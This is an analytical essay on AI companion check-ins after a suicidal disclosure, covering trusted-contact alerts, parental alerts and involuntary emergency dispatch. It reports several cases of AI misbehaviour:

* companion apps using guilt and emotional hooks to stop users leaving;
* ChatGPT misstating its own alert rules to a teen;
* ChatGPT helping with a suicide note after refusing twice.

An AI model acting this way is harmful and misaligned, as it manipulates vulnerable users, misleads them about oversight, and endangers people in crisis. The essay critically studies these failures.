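Motto and Bostrom also had to leave out 223 patients who had died within 30 days, could not be found, or had not answered three inquiries. Of this group, 15.7% died by suicide within five years. That rate is inflated because it includes people who were already dead when the team tried to reach them. Because the group was left out, the study could not show whether letters would have helped the patients who were alive but had already gone silent.

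Most of these participants had also been through a severe crisis. They had been in hospital, many of them after an attempt, and Homan and colleagues excluded trials of people who had only had suicidal thoughts. *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour* (Ng, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on whether the messages help people who have had such thoughts but not acted on them. Nadia's disclosure puts her in that group.

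No published trial seems to have tested AI-written check-ins after a crisis disclosure. The Sydney trial comes closest, and shows that people can benefit from a message they know is automatic. But staff and advisers with lived experience wrote those texts in advance, and the hospital that sent them had treated the recipients.

In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026) asked ten people aged 13 to 28, all with past suicidal thoughts or behaviour, about caring contacts that an AI would draft and their care team would approve. Most disliked the idea. One said that discovering an undisclosed AI would feel like finding "a cutout instead of having a real human being talk to you". A few saw faster replies as an advantage, usually provided that a clinician had approved the message.

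Some of this dislike may not apply to Nadia. The interviewees were imagining an AI in place of a doctor who knew them, whereas she had chosen to confide in an AI and would hear from the same one. Still, one of Yi and colleagues' participants said that automatic replies telling people to call a number did not seem helpful, and Nadia has already received one.

Ng and colleagues interviewed seven people who had received texts after a suicide attempt. The interviewees liked not having to answer, and one praised the messages for "not going all in and trying to fix something". A companion can easily write messages like these, provided the company behind it wants nothing from the reply.

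### Check-ins that serve the company

Companion companies usually have a financial interest in a user's return, since they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which grow with use. A message that brings Nadia back to the app may help her, but it also raises the app's usage figures. Critics can fairly ask whether her welfare or those figures will shape the wording after a few rounds of testing.

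For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps, say goodbye, and record the app's reply. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hook to arouse curiosity. The paper's examples include "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave". In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

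People in those experiments stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. A company that judges check-ins by counting replies will therefore count an irritated user as a success. The study looked at ordinary goodbyes rather than suicidal users, so it shows what these companies' products do when someone leaves but not how they would write to Nadia. Still, a company would be unwise to give check-ins to the same team with the same targets.

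De Freitas and colleagues also found that only 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 11.5% of those on Flourish, a wellness companion, contained a goodbye. A companion that wrote after every silence would pester most users, so a crisis disclosure has to be part of what prompts it to write again.

Unprompted messages are already part of the chatbot business. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, from leaked documents, that Meta was training customisable chatbots to follow up with users unprompted. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. It was supposed to stop if the user ignored the first follow-up.

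Stopping after one unanswered message is a good rule for a suicidal user too, unless she has agreed to more. The five-message minimum would be a poor rule for her because it would exclude a person who opened the app for the first time, disclosed suicidal thoughts in the second message and disappeared. It makes sense for a company that wants to write only to interested customers.

### A check-in for Nadia

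If the companion asks for consent to check in only when the user discloses, it won't get an answer from users who go silent straight afterwards, and they are the people the check-in is meant for. The companion's first reply to Nadia, at 1:12, could have said, "If you stop writing, may I send you a message later tonight and another tomorrow? You won't have to answer." But Nadia did not answer that reply.

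The company can ask for permission earlier, when the user sets up the app or first allows notifications, in plain words that mention suicidal thoughts. The companion then asks again after a disclosure. If the user answers neither time, a reasonable compromise is to send one silent message. It intrudes very little, and few of the San Francisco patients objected to 24 letters, which is some evidence that one message will not offend many people. The companion should send more only if the user says yes. If the user has said no or turned notifications off, it should send nothing outside the app.

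Suppose Nadia agreed to check-ins when she installed the app. Three messages would then be a sensible limit.

| When | On the lock screen | Inside the app |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 1:43 a.m. | "New message", without sound | "You don't need to answer this. I'm an AI and can't tell how you're doing, but you can keep writing here. If you'd like a person instead, you can call or text 988 now." |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | "New message" | "Good morning, Nadia. Last night sounded really hard. There's no need to reply or explain. If today is hard too, people at 988 are there by phone or text." |
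| The next Tuesday, 7 p.m. | "New message" | "Hi Nadia. I won't keep bringing up last week, but you can talk about it here any time, or about anything else. 988 is still there if you want a person." |

If she writes first, the app cancels the remaining check-ins. Otherwise, they end after the third message. The times are a judgement that no trial has tested. The 1:43 message makes no sound because she may be asleep, so she could miss it when she needs it. The app could let users choose in advance whether night-time check-ins should ring.

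None of the messages contains a question. Nadia has already left "Are you safe right now?" unanswered, and asking again would turn a friendly message into a second demand. The companion also doesn't say that it has been worried or has missed her. Nobody can verify such a claim from an AI, and it would make her responsible for comforting the companion. Nor does the companion hint that something interesting is waiting in the app.

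Each message includes a number she can use to reach a person, because she may be more ready to talk to someone on Tuesday morning than she was at 1:12. The number has to work where she lives, and it comes last so that the message doesn't read like the automatic replies that the interviewee in Yi and colleagues' study disliked.

Carter and colleagues put their postcards in sealed envelopes. Phone notifications need similar privacy, because a partner or parent may see the screen first. A notification that reads "Are you feeling safer today?" could expose Nadia's secret to whoever is sitting next to her, so it should say only "New message". The app's name may also be revealing if it advertises emotional support, so users should be able to hide it too. E-mail and text messages need the same care, since other people may share the account or read them on another device.

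If Nadia replies at 1:44, something has to be ready to respond. The Sydney system could not receive replies, and in the military trial a person handled them. A companion can answer within seconds, which is an advantage at that hour, but the software will be handling a suicidal person alone unless the company has arranged a way to transfer her to a human. Starting to check in may also change the company's legal obligations. The company should promise only the messages it can reliably send, because a user told to expect one tomorrow may notice when it doesn't come.

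A company might also want to use the check-in as a test, and alert someone if Nadia doesn't respond within an hour. The message would then demand a reply, so "You don't need to answer this" would be false. It would also be dangerous, because she might believe it, go to sleep and wake to find a relative at the door. If silence has a consequence, the message has to state it, and the trials of caring contacts then don't support sending it. Whether she has opened the message is a weaker signal that requires nothing from her, but it shows only that someone had the phone.

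### When she comes back and talks about something else

On Thursday evening Nadia opens the app and asks for help with a message to her landlord about a broken boiler, but doesn't mention Tuesday.

The companion could write the message without mentioning her disclosure. That would spare her embarrassment, and it would be the right choice if her return proved that she was well, but it shows only that she is alive and has a broken boiler. Saying nothing may also suggest that the subject is closed, or that the companion didn't take it seriously. The companion could instead refuse to discuss the landlord until she has answered questions about her safety, but that would teach her to keep quiet next time.

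A better reply raises the subject once and makes clear that the help doesn't depend on her answer. The companion could write, "Yes, I can help with that. I also remember what you told me the other night. Have you had thoughts of suicide since then, including today? You can skip that question, and I'll help with the landlord either way."

A direct question is appropriate now because she is there to answer it. The 988 Lifeline requires its counsellors to ask everyone whether they have had suicidal thoughts in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything today to harm themselves. The companion can wait to ask the second question until a reply suggests she is still at risk.

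If Nadia says it was just a bad night, the companion can thank her for answering, say that she can bring the subject up again whenever she wants, and write to the landlord. It shouldn't cross-examine her. If she ignores the question and repeats her request, it should help her and not raise the subject again that evening, unless something new suggests danger. If she says yes, the message to the landlord can wait a few minutes while the companion asks about today and offers to connect her with a person.

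Some requests deserve more attention because of what Nadia disclosed. If she had asked for help finding a new home for her cat, the companion would have reason to ask about Tuesday before helping her write the advertisement. It should ask openly and not assume the worst, since she might be moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets. Without a note of the disclosure, the companion would treat this as an ordinary request about a cat.

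After Nadia has answered once, the companion should return to the subject only if she does or if she shows new signs of risk. If it brought up Tuesday every time she opened the app, she would have good reason to regret the one sentence she wrote at 1:12 in the morning. The company should also delete the note after a period that it has told her about.

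## The case for telling someone the user chose

If Nadia's phone is face down in the kitchen, a check-in at 1:43 won't help her, but her sister could ring the doorbell. People who favour trusted contacts want the companion to be able to alert someone like her sister, provided Nadia chose that person and agreed to this beforehand.

The argument depends on Nadia agreeing before a crisis. On an ordinary afternoon in March, she can think more clearly than in a crisis about who would stay calm and who must never find out. If the company later sends an alert, it is carrying out her decision instead of guessing what is good for her.

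Some people who have been suicidal want to choose a contact in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes focus groups that Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who recommends caring contacts to AI companies, held with members of her organisation's peer support groups. They wanted to make the choice "while they were thinking clearly". But as Whiteside describes it, they wanted somebody they could reach out to themselves, which supports naming a contact more clearly than it supports letting software message that person.

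### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026 for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. Suppose Nadia's companion is ChatGPT and she wants to name her sister, Leila. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. Nadia enters Leila's details in the settings. She can name only one person, who must be an adult.
2. Leila receives an invitation that explains the role, and has one week to accept. If she declines, Nadia can ask someone else.
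3. Software monitors Nadia's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds them, ChatGPT tells Nadia that it may notify Leila. It also encourages her to contact Leila herself and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, Leila receives a brief alert by email, text message or in the app. It gives the general reason and encourages her to check in, without any details of the chat.

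Because of the notice in the fourth step, Nadia doesn't first learn about an alert from a worried phone call. According to OpenAI's help page, reviewers won't see the conversation and no alert will go out unless the user receives that notice. Nadia can remove Leila in the settings at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether this would stop an alert already under review.

Under OpenAI's published steps, what Nadia wrote can trigger a review, but her silence can't. If her message at 1:12 starts one, the steps don't require her to stay in the conversation, so Leila could hear about it after Nadia has put down her phone. If the message falls below the threshold for review, her failure to answer "Are you safe right now?" does not count as a further sign. OpenAI has not published the exact threshold, and Nadia's message may well fall below it because it mentioned no plan or intent.

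### When the contact is a parent

Teenagers have less choice about who gets alerted. At OpenAI, a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and alerts are then on by default. Either can start or end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager ends it. The link ends when the teenager turns 18, so a young adult who still wants someone to receive alerts has to set up Trusted Contact.

Meta alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time (Meta, *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). In July 2026 it extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags chats and a person reviews each one before an alert goes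 out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway. The chat alerts began in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean edition of its parental controls announcement, similarly argues that it is better to alert a parent when there may be no real danger than to stay silent.

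Neither company has fully explained in public what it will do when a parent cannot be reached. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working on a process for contacting the police, but it has not published that process. Meta does not mention unreachable parents in its announcement, but it says it is building a way to contact emergency services about anyone, adult or teenager, who seems at imminent risk in a conversation with Meta AI. That could serve as a fallback, though Meta does not present it as one.

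Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, took a different approach. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a weekly activity report that users under 18 can choose to send to a parent, and which does not include their conversations. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) also describes an activity summary. A parent might notice from the report that a child was spending more time on the app, but would not learn that the child had mentioned suicide the night before.

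The company then barred under-18s from its chatbots in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025), though ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Safety Center* (2026), an archive of company policies, still recorded the reporting tool in July 2026. In October the company filed for bankruptcy protection to arrange a sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned that the service would close unless a buyer kept it running. A trusted contact arrangement can fail the same way, because the promise to alert someone lasts only as long as the company, or a successor that honours the promise, stays in business.

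### Whether the alerts arrive

The best independent evidence concerns teenagers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. The testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Across all their crisis testing between July and September 2026, which included older accounts, they received four alerts. Two arrived before OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT in August, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the relevant subject.

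Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) has the post-launch count in its headline, which makes the system look worse than it was. Psychiatrists judged that only 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. One alert can reasonably cover many messages from the same child, but the three-day delay is much harder to excuse.

Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Four alerts are too few to establish this, and the accounts that produced them were paid, while the new accounts were free. Some of the new accounts may also have been linked too recently for alerts to work. If the inference is right and Trusted Contact, the adult feature, works the same way, it would be least reliable for someone like Nadia, who is disclosing for the first time.

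No one seems to have published an independent test of the adult feature, and OpenAI has published no figures on what happens to users after an alert. A spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The public cannot tell what share of users have a contact, how often reviewers meet the one-hour target, or whether anyone reached a user in time. OpenAI could release the first two figures without revealing anything about an individual. Answering the third question would require careful follow-up with users and contacts.

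### Agreeing beforehand what silence will mean

Psychiatry has a more developed form of advance consent, the psychiatric advance directive. In it, a person who is well states which treatment they would accept in a future crisis and, often, who may speak for them. It usually takes effect only when the person loses the capacity to make decisions.

Trusted Contact does not require the user to have lost capacity. Nadia may be thinking clearly at 1:12 and may have changed her mind about telling Leila. Letting her remove Leila at any time respects that, but it also lets her cancel the arrangement at the moment she had planned for. Some legal systems address this by preventing a person who has lost capacity from revoking a directive. An AI company would have no good basis for copying that rule, since its reviewers would have to judge capacity from a chat log.

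Companies could more safely copy a directive's level of detail. Nadia could write a note to be sent to Leila with any alert, saying that Nadia prefers a phone call to a text, that a neighbour has a key, and that Leila shouldn't tell their mother. Leila would then know what Nadia wanted without seeing anything Nadia had told the companion.

Phones and watches already have features that respond to silence. With Apple's Check In, a person walking home can tell a friend when they expect to arrive. If they haven't arrived by then, the phone prompts them to confirm they are all right, and if they don't respond within 15 minutes, it sends the friend their location. An Apple Watch can detect a hard fall, and if the wearer then stays still for about a minute, it can call emergency services and message their emergency contacts.

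These features work because an earlier event makes the silence informative. The walker chose an arrival time and missed it, and the watch detected a fall. Nadia never told the companion when she would write again, so her silence at 1:45 doesn't break an agreement.

A companion could offer to let users set a rule in advance for when it should contact someone they chose. For example, a user named Nadia might write this rule in the settings: "If I mention suicide and haven't written again by nine the next morning, ask me if I'm all right. If I don't answer within an hour, tell Leila." The rule would apply even if she stopped writing right after her disclosure. Because she wrote it, she would know what would happen if she missed a message. Any check-in would have to mention the one-hour deadline.

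OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI do not describe an alert of this kind. Such an alert would produce false alarms whenever Nadia overslept or her battery died, and she could answer "I'm fine" when she wasn't. A nine o'clock deadline would not help her at two in the morning. The alert would mainly help in a crisis that was still unfolding the next day, or when someone was hurt and alone but could still be saved.

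### Users who would name nobody

Sophie Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT, though she had people she could have named, including a best friend. NPR reports that the two were very close. Trusted Contact did not exist when she died in February 2025, so nobody can know whether she would have used it. But her case suggests that having friends and family is not enough if a user does not want them to know.

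Some users may confide in a chatbot for that reason, as Futurism pointed out before the feature launched. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone may therefore be more reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it.

Other users have never heard of the feature. The NPR reporter, who uses ChatGPT, had never seen it mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account saw nothing about it during sign-up. When the colleague asked ChatGPT about it by voice, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI's spokesperson said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature in text chats when a user seems suicidal and very distressed.

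A suggestion at 1:12 would probably come too late to help Nadia that night, because Leila would have to wake up and accept the invitation before she could receive an alert. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. A company could ask users to name someone at sign-up, as a doctor's surgery asks for an emergency contact, and ask again some months later. Some people would still not name anyone, and the company would have only its other options for helping them.

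Parental alerts have the same gap. Torney (2025) told US senators in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. A parent who doesn't know about the chatbot has little reason to link an account. Common Sense Media argues that parental controls on social media fail most families because people don't understand them or don't use them.

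### What a contact can do with an alert

Suppose Nadia did name Leila, the software flagged her message, and the reviewers met their target. The alert could reach Leila at 2:10, when her phone is probably on silent. OpenAI requires an email address for a contact and only recommends adding a phone number, so the alert might sit in an inbox until morning. There is no second contact to try, though letting users name two or three people in order would be a simple improvement. Contacts can also ask to be removed, but OpenAI warns that this can take up to a week, so an alert could go to someone who no longer wants the role.

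When Leila does wake, she cannot tell from the alert whether Nadia wrote ten minutes ago or six hours ago, or whether Nadia has used the app since. OpenAI's sample alert says that it "recently" detected a conversation about suicide. Common Sense Media complains that the alerts its testers received also gave no time for the conversation. Adding the time would help Leila decide whether to phone or drive over, without revealing anything Nadia wrote.

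Leila may also not know what to say. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), a piece about Meta's alerts, asks parents how prepared they are for the conversation that follows one. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* sensibly recommends a calm, private conversation and a direct question about suicide, and warns against guilt and making light of the person's feelings. If Leila can't reach Nadia, it suggests that she try another way, consider asking someone else to check on Nadia, and call emergency services if she believes the danger is immediate. This advice is easier to take in when Nadia adds Leila as a contact than when Leila is half awake and frightened.

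The same advice shows a limit to Nadia's consent: she agreed to Leila being told, but she does not control what Leila does next. If Leila calls the police, an arrangement meant to avoid involuntary dispatch will have led to it, with a relative making the decision instead of the company. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, but a sister who slept through the alert might still blame herself for years.

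For some users, the person who would be alerted is part of the danger. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. A tester writing as Amara said that he would "def kill me" if ChatGPT contacted him. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and OpenAI does not explain what reviewers should do when a child says that an alert would put them at risk. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight. Such a contact could protect Amara only if her father did not have to approve the choice. OpenAI still limits Trusted Contact to adults.

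Adults can avoid naming a person who frightens them, but a controlling partner might insist on being named, or a relationship might turn abusive after the partner has agreed to be the contact. Private reminders to review the contact would help in some of these cases.

### Users who change what they say

Someone who knows that certain words may alert her sister can avoid them. She can also move to another chatbot or, on ChatGPT, to a work account or voice mode, neither of which had the trusted contact feature when OpenAI and NPR last described it. No published study seems to have measured whether people with a trusted contact disclose less. The effect is probably smaller than it would be if relatives were alerted without asking the user, since only people who opted in would have a reason to hold back. But if Nadia names Leila as her contact in March and regrets it by November, she may find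 it easier to stop mentioning suicide than to explain to Leila why she removed her.

A companion that misstates its own rules causes a different problem. Common Sense Media's testers saw ChatGPT state that it would not contact parents, even though the teenager's account was linked to a parent's and alerts were switched on. A teenager who believed this might disclose more because of the false assurance, and might not trust the next adult who promised confidentiality. The company can prevent this by giving the model the current alert settings and testing what it tells users about them.

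### An hour at night

OpenAI's one-hour target is fast for human review but too slow for some crises. The target also covers only the review. The software has to flag the message first, and the contact then has to see the alert and reach the user.

Faster alerts are possible. When Common Sense Media evaluated mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps presumably handle far fewer conversations than ChatGPT, but a phone call is more likely than an email to wake someone at night.

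Skipping the review would save more time, but it would send many more false alarms, and a contact who had received several might stop responding. A company could skip it only when a user reports an attempt in progress and has chosen that setting. Nadia could discuss the setting with Leila when naming her as a contact, because mistakes would affect them both.

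## The case for sending emergency help without consent

Suppose instead that Nadia has named no contact, and that her message at 1:12 said she wanted to die, meant to kill herself before morning and had the means. Then she stopped replying. The company has no contact to alert, and a check-in will help only if she reads it. People who favour involuntary dispatch think the company should now ask the emergency services to find her, whether or not she would agree.

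Supporters' main argument is that only one of the two possible mistakes can be put right. If an ambulance goes to Nadia and she was in no danger, she may be frightened, humiliated and angry, but she can complain, delete the app and warn other people. If nobody goes and she dies, nobody can ask her afterwards whether she wanted to be left alone. Many suicidal crises are brief, so overriding her wishes for one night may give her years of making her own decisions.

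The 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) makes the same points about ambivalence and narrowed thinking as the panel of helpline experts, and adds that psychosis, alcohol or drugs can further impair a person's decisions. If any of this is true of Nadia, what she wanted at 1:12 is a poor guide to what she would want the next day.

Silence strengthens this case because Nadia hasn't given a refusal that others can weigh, as she would have if she had argued against an ambulance. She may also be unconscious, and then she couldn't give consent even if the company waited for it.

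Supporters can accept that dispatch may cause harm and still favour it because they believe a likely death is worse. The 988 Lifeline itself trains counsellors on police violence, trauma and hospital bills, and Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that the network's policies compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy.

### Whether companion users want rescue

The 988 Lifeline infers ambivalence from a person's decision to call "a service whose stated mission is suicide prevention". That is fair for its own callers, who could have told nobody. But neither this inference nor the experts' similar argument about what callers implicitly understand applies to Nadia, who only opened her usual app.

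Some people may choose a chatbot because it can't send emergency help. Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log* that she thinks many users confide in chatbots because the software "does not have the power to rat them out". Reiley wrote in her 2025 New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, that Sophie told ChatGPT she didn't plan to open up to anyone about her suicidal thoughts.

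But a person can want secrecy without wanting to die. Around early November 2024, Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but added, "I really don't want to", because of what it would do to her family. She stated her ambivalence directly, so nobody had to infer it from her choice of service.

A companion user may be deeply unsure about dying yet quite sure that the companion should tell no one. The company can't treat that doubt about dying as partial consent to a rescue. It has to justify sending help by the danger and the user's impaired judgement, so it needs better evidence of both than a service whose callers may be looking for help.

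A company could at least tell users in advance that it may send emergency help. The 988 Lifeline's *988 Feedback* page, which has a message form that isn't meant for counselling, warns that staff may contact 911 or the police if a message shows imminent risk. A companion could give the same warning at sign-up and again after a disclosure. Dispatch would then surprise users less, though reading a warning does not amount to consent.

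### The 988 Lifeline's policy

The most detailed public rules for involuntary dispatch in the US are in the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) and its supplemental guide. The line is a network of local crisis centres, and each one must have a written policy consistent with these rules. A conversation goes through the following steps:

1. The counsellor asks the line's two standard questions, about recent suicidal thoughts and self-harm that day. In a chat, the guide recommends doing this within roughly the first five to seven messages.
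2. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting, and "buffers" such as supportive people and reasons for living. If the person has already harmed themselves, the counsellor finds out whether an attempt is in progress.
3. If the risk is imminent, the counsellor looks for the least invasive way to make the person safe, with their participation. This could be a safety plan, a relative who comes over, or a visit from a mobile crisis team.
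4. If the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety, or an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency help with or without consent. A supervisor has to be available at all hours and ideally approves the request first.
5. The centre confirms that responders reached the person, for example by staying on the line or checking with the emergency call centre. If they didn't, staff can try the person again, contact a relative or therapist, or ask the police to keep checking.
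6. A supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive could have worked.

The policy calls involuntary dispatch a last resort, but the counsellor must send help once its conditions are met. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that around 1% of callers receive an involuntary rescue. Under the guide, a counsellor may find imminent risk when a person states a desire and an intent to die and is capable of carrying it out. In this section's version of the case, Nadia has stated all three, whereas in the original she disclosed only suicidal thoughts.

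The 988 Lifeline last revised the policy in June 2024 and was due to review it by 27 May 2026. It doesn't seem to have published a later version. It updated the guide in February 2025 and reviewed it that May.

### When the person stops replying

The public policy and guide don't specify what a counsellor should do when a chat goes silent, which leaves the matter open to interpretation. Centres that answer chats and texts must give their counsellors extra training, which may cover it.

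The important words are "unwilling and/or unable". A counsellor could decide that a person who has stopped answering is unable to cooperate, and that no gentler option remains once messages and phone calls have failed. Another could object that the policy requires an attempt to collaborate first, which is impossible with someone who has gone. The first reading makes more sense if the person was already at imminent risk when they stopped writing, because under the second, someone who collapsed during a chat would get less help than someone who stayed to argue. But a counsellor can't infer from silence an intent that the person never expressed, so the first reading wouldn't justify sending police to the original Nadia.

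Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* sets out what the local centre's counsellors should do when a chat or text conversation ends without a confirmed safety plan and the person is still at risk. If the counsellor has a phone number, they can call up to twice within a minute, without leaving a message. If the person doesn't answer, the counsellor consults a supervisor, who reads the transcript and decides whether to start a rescue or a safety check.

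When a texter goes silent, an experienced person at this centre promptly decides what to do, based partly on what the texter wrote beforehand. A companion company could do the same if it had Nadia's number and someone on duty to read the transcript. The calls might wake a partner, but they would reveal little if the caller left no voicemail.

The 2018 handbook of the Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs, advised responders to end a text session after 15 minutes of silence, with a reminder to get in touch again in a crisis. *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general, examines a death that followed a session that ended this way.

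A veteran in their thirties texted the line at 10:14 one night in early 2021 and disclosed a suicidal plan. They also described something that outside experts and one of the line's reviewers later interpreted as an attempt. Their last text arrived at 11:02. The responder kept writing until about 11:29, then closed the conversation and recorded that it had ended normally. The autopsy report gave the time of death as 11:40.

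The inspectors accepted that closing the session was consistent with the guidance if the responder believed the veteran was not at imminent risk and had a safety plan. But the veteran never confirmed they would follow the plan, which relied on a relative at home. The veteran had offered to let the responder talk to that relative later, but the responder didn't accept the offer. The inspectors would have expected the responder to phone the veteran once the texts went unanswered. In testimony to Congress, VA OIG (2024) added that the responder had not considered immediate rescue efforts. Nobody asked the sheriff for a welfare check until three days later.

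This case strongly supports dispatch. The veteran had written enough to justify urgent action, and 38 minutes passed between the last text and the recorded time of death. A responder who waited the 15 minutes would still have had 23 left, though nobody can know whether help would have arrived in time. But the responder's worst mistake came before the silence, when they failed to follow up on what the veteran had disclosed. A company whose software made the same mistake would misread the silence too.

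### Crisis Text Line and Facebook

Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text, has one person talk to the texter and another decide whether to send emergency help. Its software puts the most urgent messages at the front of the queue. A volunteer then asks about thoughts of suicide, a plan, access to the means, and whether the texter expects to act within 24 to 48 hours. If all four are present, the volunteer tries to agree on a safety plan with the texter.

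If that fails, a supervisor with clinical training can begin what the charity calls an active rescue. The supervisor uses the texter's phone number and carrier to contact a local 911 centre. Meanwhile, the volunteer keeps texting, so the texter can still agree to a plan and isn't alone while they wait.

In 2020 the charity reported that 0.82% of conversations led to active rescues. On the same page, it calculated that 1% of conversations involved imminent risk and 40% of those ended in a rescue, which would be 0.4% of all conversations. Its figure of about 28 rescues a day would mean about 3,400 conversations a day at the higher rate and 7,000 at the lower one. Because the two rates conflict, the figures show only that rescues were rare at the time.

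A texter who disappears after the second question never completes this assessment. Crisis Text Line doesn't explain in its public account what the supervisor does then. The volunteer crisis line that required a second risk rating had the same gap. Any companion that copies a sequence of questions will have it too, unless the company decides what to do with an unfinished assessment.

Facebook offers a precedent from outside crisis counselling. In 2017 it began using software to find posts and live videos in which someone seemed suicidal. Trained staff reviewed them and, in urgent cases, asked local emergency services to make a wellness check. That November, Facebook reported more than 100 such checks in a month. It left the European Union out of the programme.

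The programme showed that a platform with no clinical relationship to its users could get responders to act on its reports. But friends can usually see a Facebook post and reply to it or report it, and the person who wrote it presumably expected someone to read it. Nadia wrote to an app in private. No friend saw her message, so she may need the company's help more than a Facebook user would, but she also had more reason to expect the company to keep it private. Facebook's parent, Meta, will face this difficulty if it goes ahead with emergency calls about Meta AI conversations.

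### What Sophie Rottenberg's mother asks for

Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, mostly used ChatGPT for tasks such as recipes and job applications, according to NPR, but she also gave it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, it urged her to reach out to someone immediately and asked how it could keep supporting her, but it did not alert anyone.

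In December she told her parents that she was suicidal. They drove to collect her, and she persuaded them that the danger had passed. She died about two months later. She had also asked ChatGPT to help with a suicide note. It refused twice and then helped.

Her parents decided not to sue. Reiley, a journalist, has campaigned for changes instead. She makes her clearest demand in RTÉ's *Behind the Story*, where she distinguishes suicidal thoughts from a statement such as "I'm going to kill myself next Tuesday" and wants such a statement to trigger "a mechanism by which it alerts authorities". In her essay, she also suggests that a chatbot could require a user to complete a safety plan before it gives more advice. She told Hepburn she wanted a "secondary mode" that would switch on when a user disclosed an explicit plan, and might involve outside help. She admitted she didn't know how to reconcile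 this with privacy, and she doubts companies will act without legislation.

Alerting the authorities as soon as someone names a day would go further than the crisis lines' rules. Crisis Text Line asks about the next 24 to 48 hours, and the 988 Lifeline's guide defines imminent risk as likely serious harm "in the very near future". Rottenberg wrote her message in early November, when Thanksgiving was still weeks away. A 988 counsellor who read it would have had to assess her safety and work on a plan with her, but probably would not have sent the police that day.

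Those rules suit services that may speak to a person only once. Even when 988 centres follow up, they typically first get in touch again 24 to 72 hours later, and chat users must consent to it, according to Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025). A companion that stores conversations could record the date, raise the subject with the user as the day approached, and have a trained person review the conversation beforehand. A request for a suicide note should prompt an earlier review, because it can mean the person is getting ready to act.

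Rottenberg kept writing for months after she disclosed a plan, so a system that waited for her to stop replying would have missed most of the chances to help her. Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins suicide prevention specialist, wants companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained human can join the conversation while the user is still there. That seems the better first response to a plan with a date, because the human could ask questions to find out whether emergency responders are needed.

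In her essay, Reiley writes that a human therapist might have had her daughter Sophie committed to hospital, but that nobody can know whether this would have saved her. She also thinks that fear of being committed may be why Sophie hid her worst thoughts from her actual therapist.

### What a company would need

A company that decides to send help has to find the user first. According to NENA (2022), the association for US emergency call centres, crisis line staff trying to find an anonymous chat user look up the user's IP address to get a rough area, then phone the emergency call centre there. Internet providers won't give a customer's details to a crisis line, but they will give them to an emergency call centre without a subpoena when the customer's life is at imminent risk. The crisis line therefore has to give the call centre the IP address, the date and time of the chat, and the name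 of the provider.

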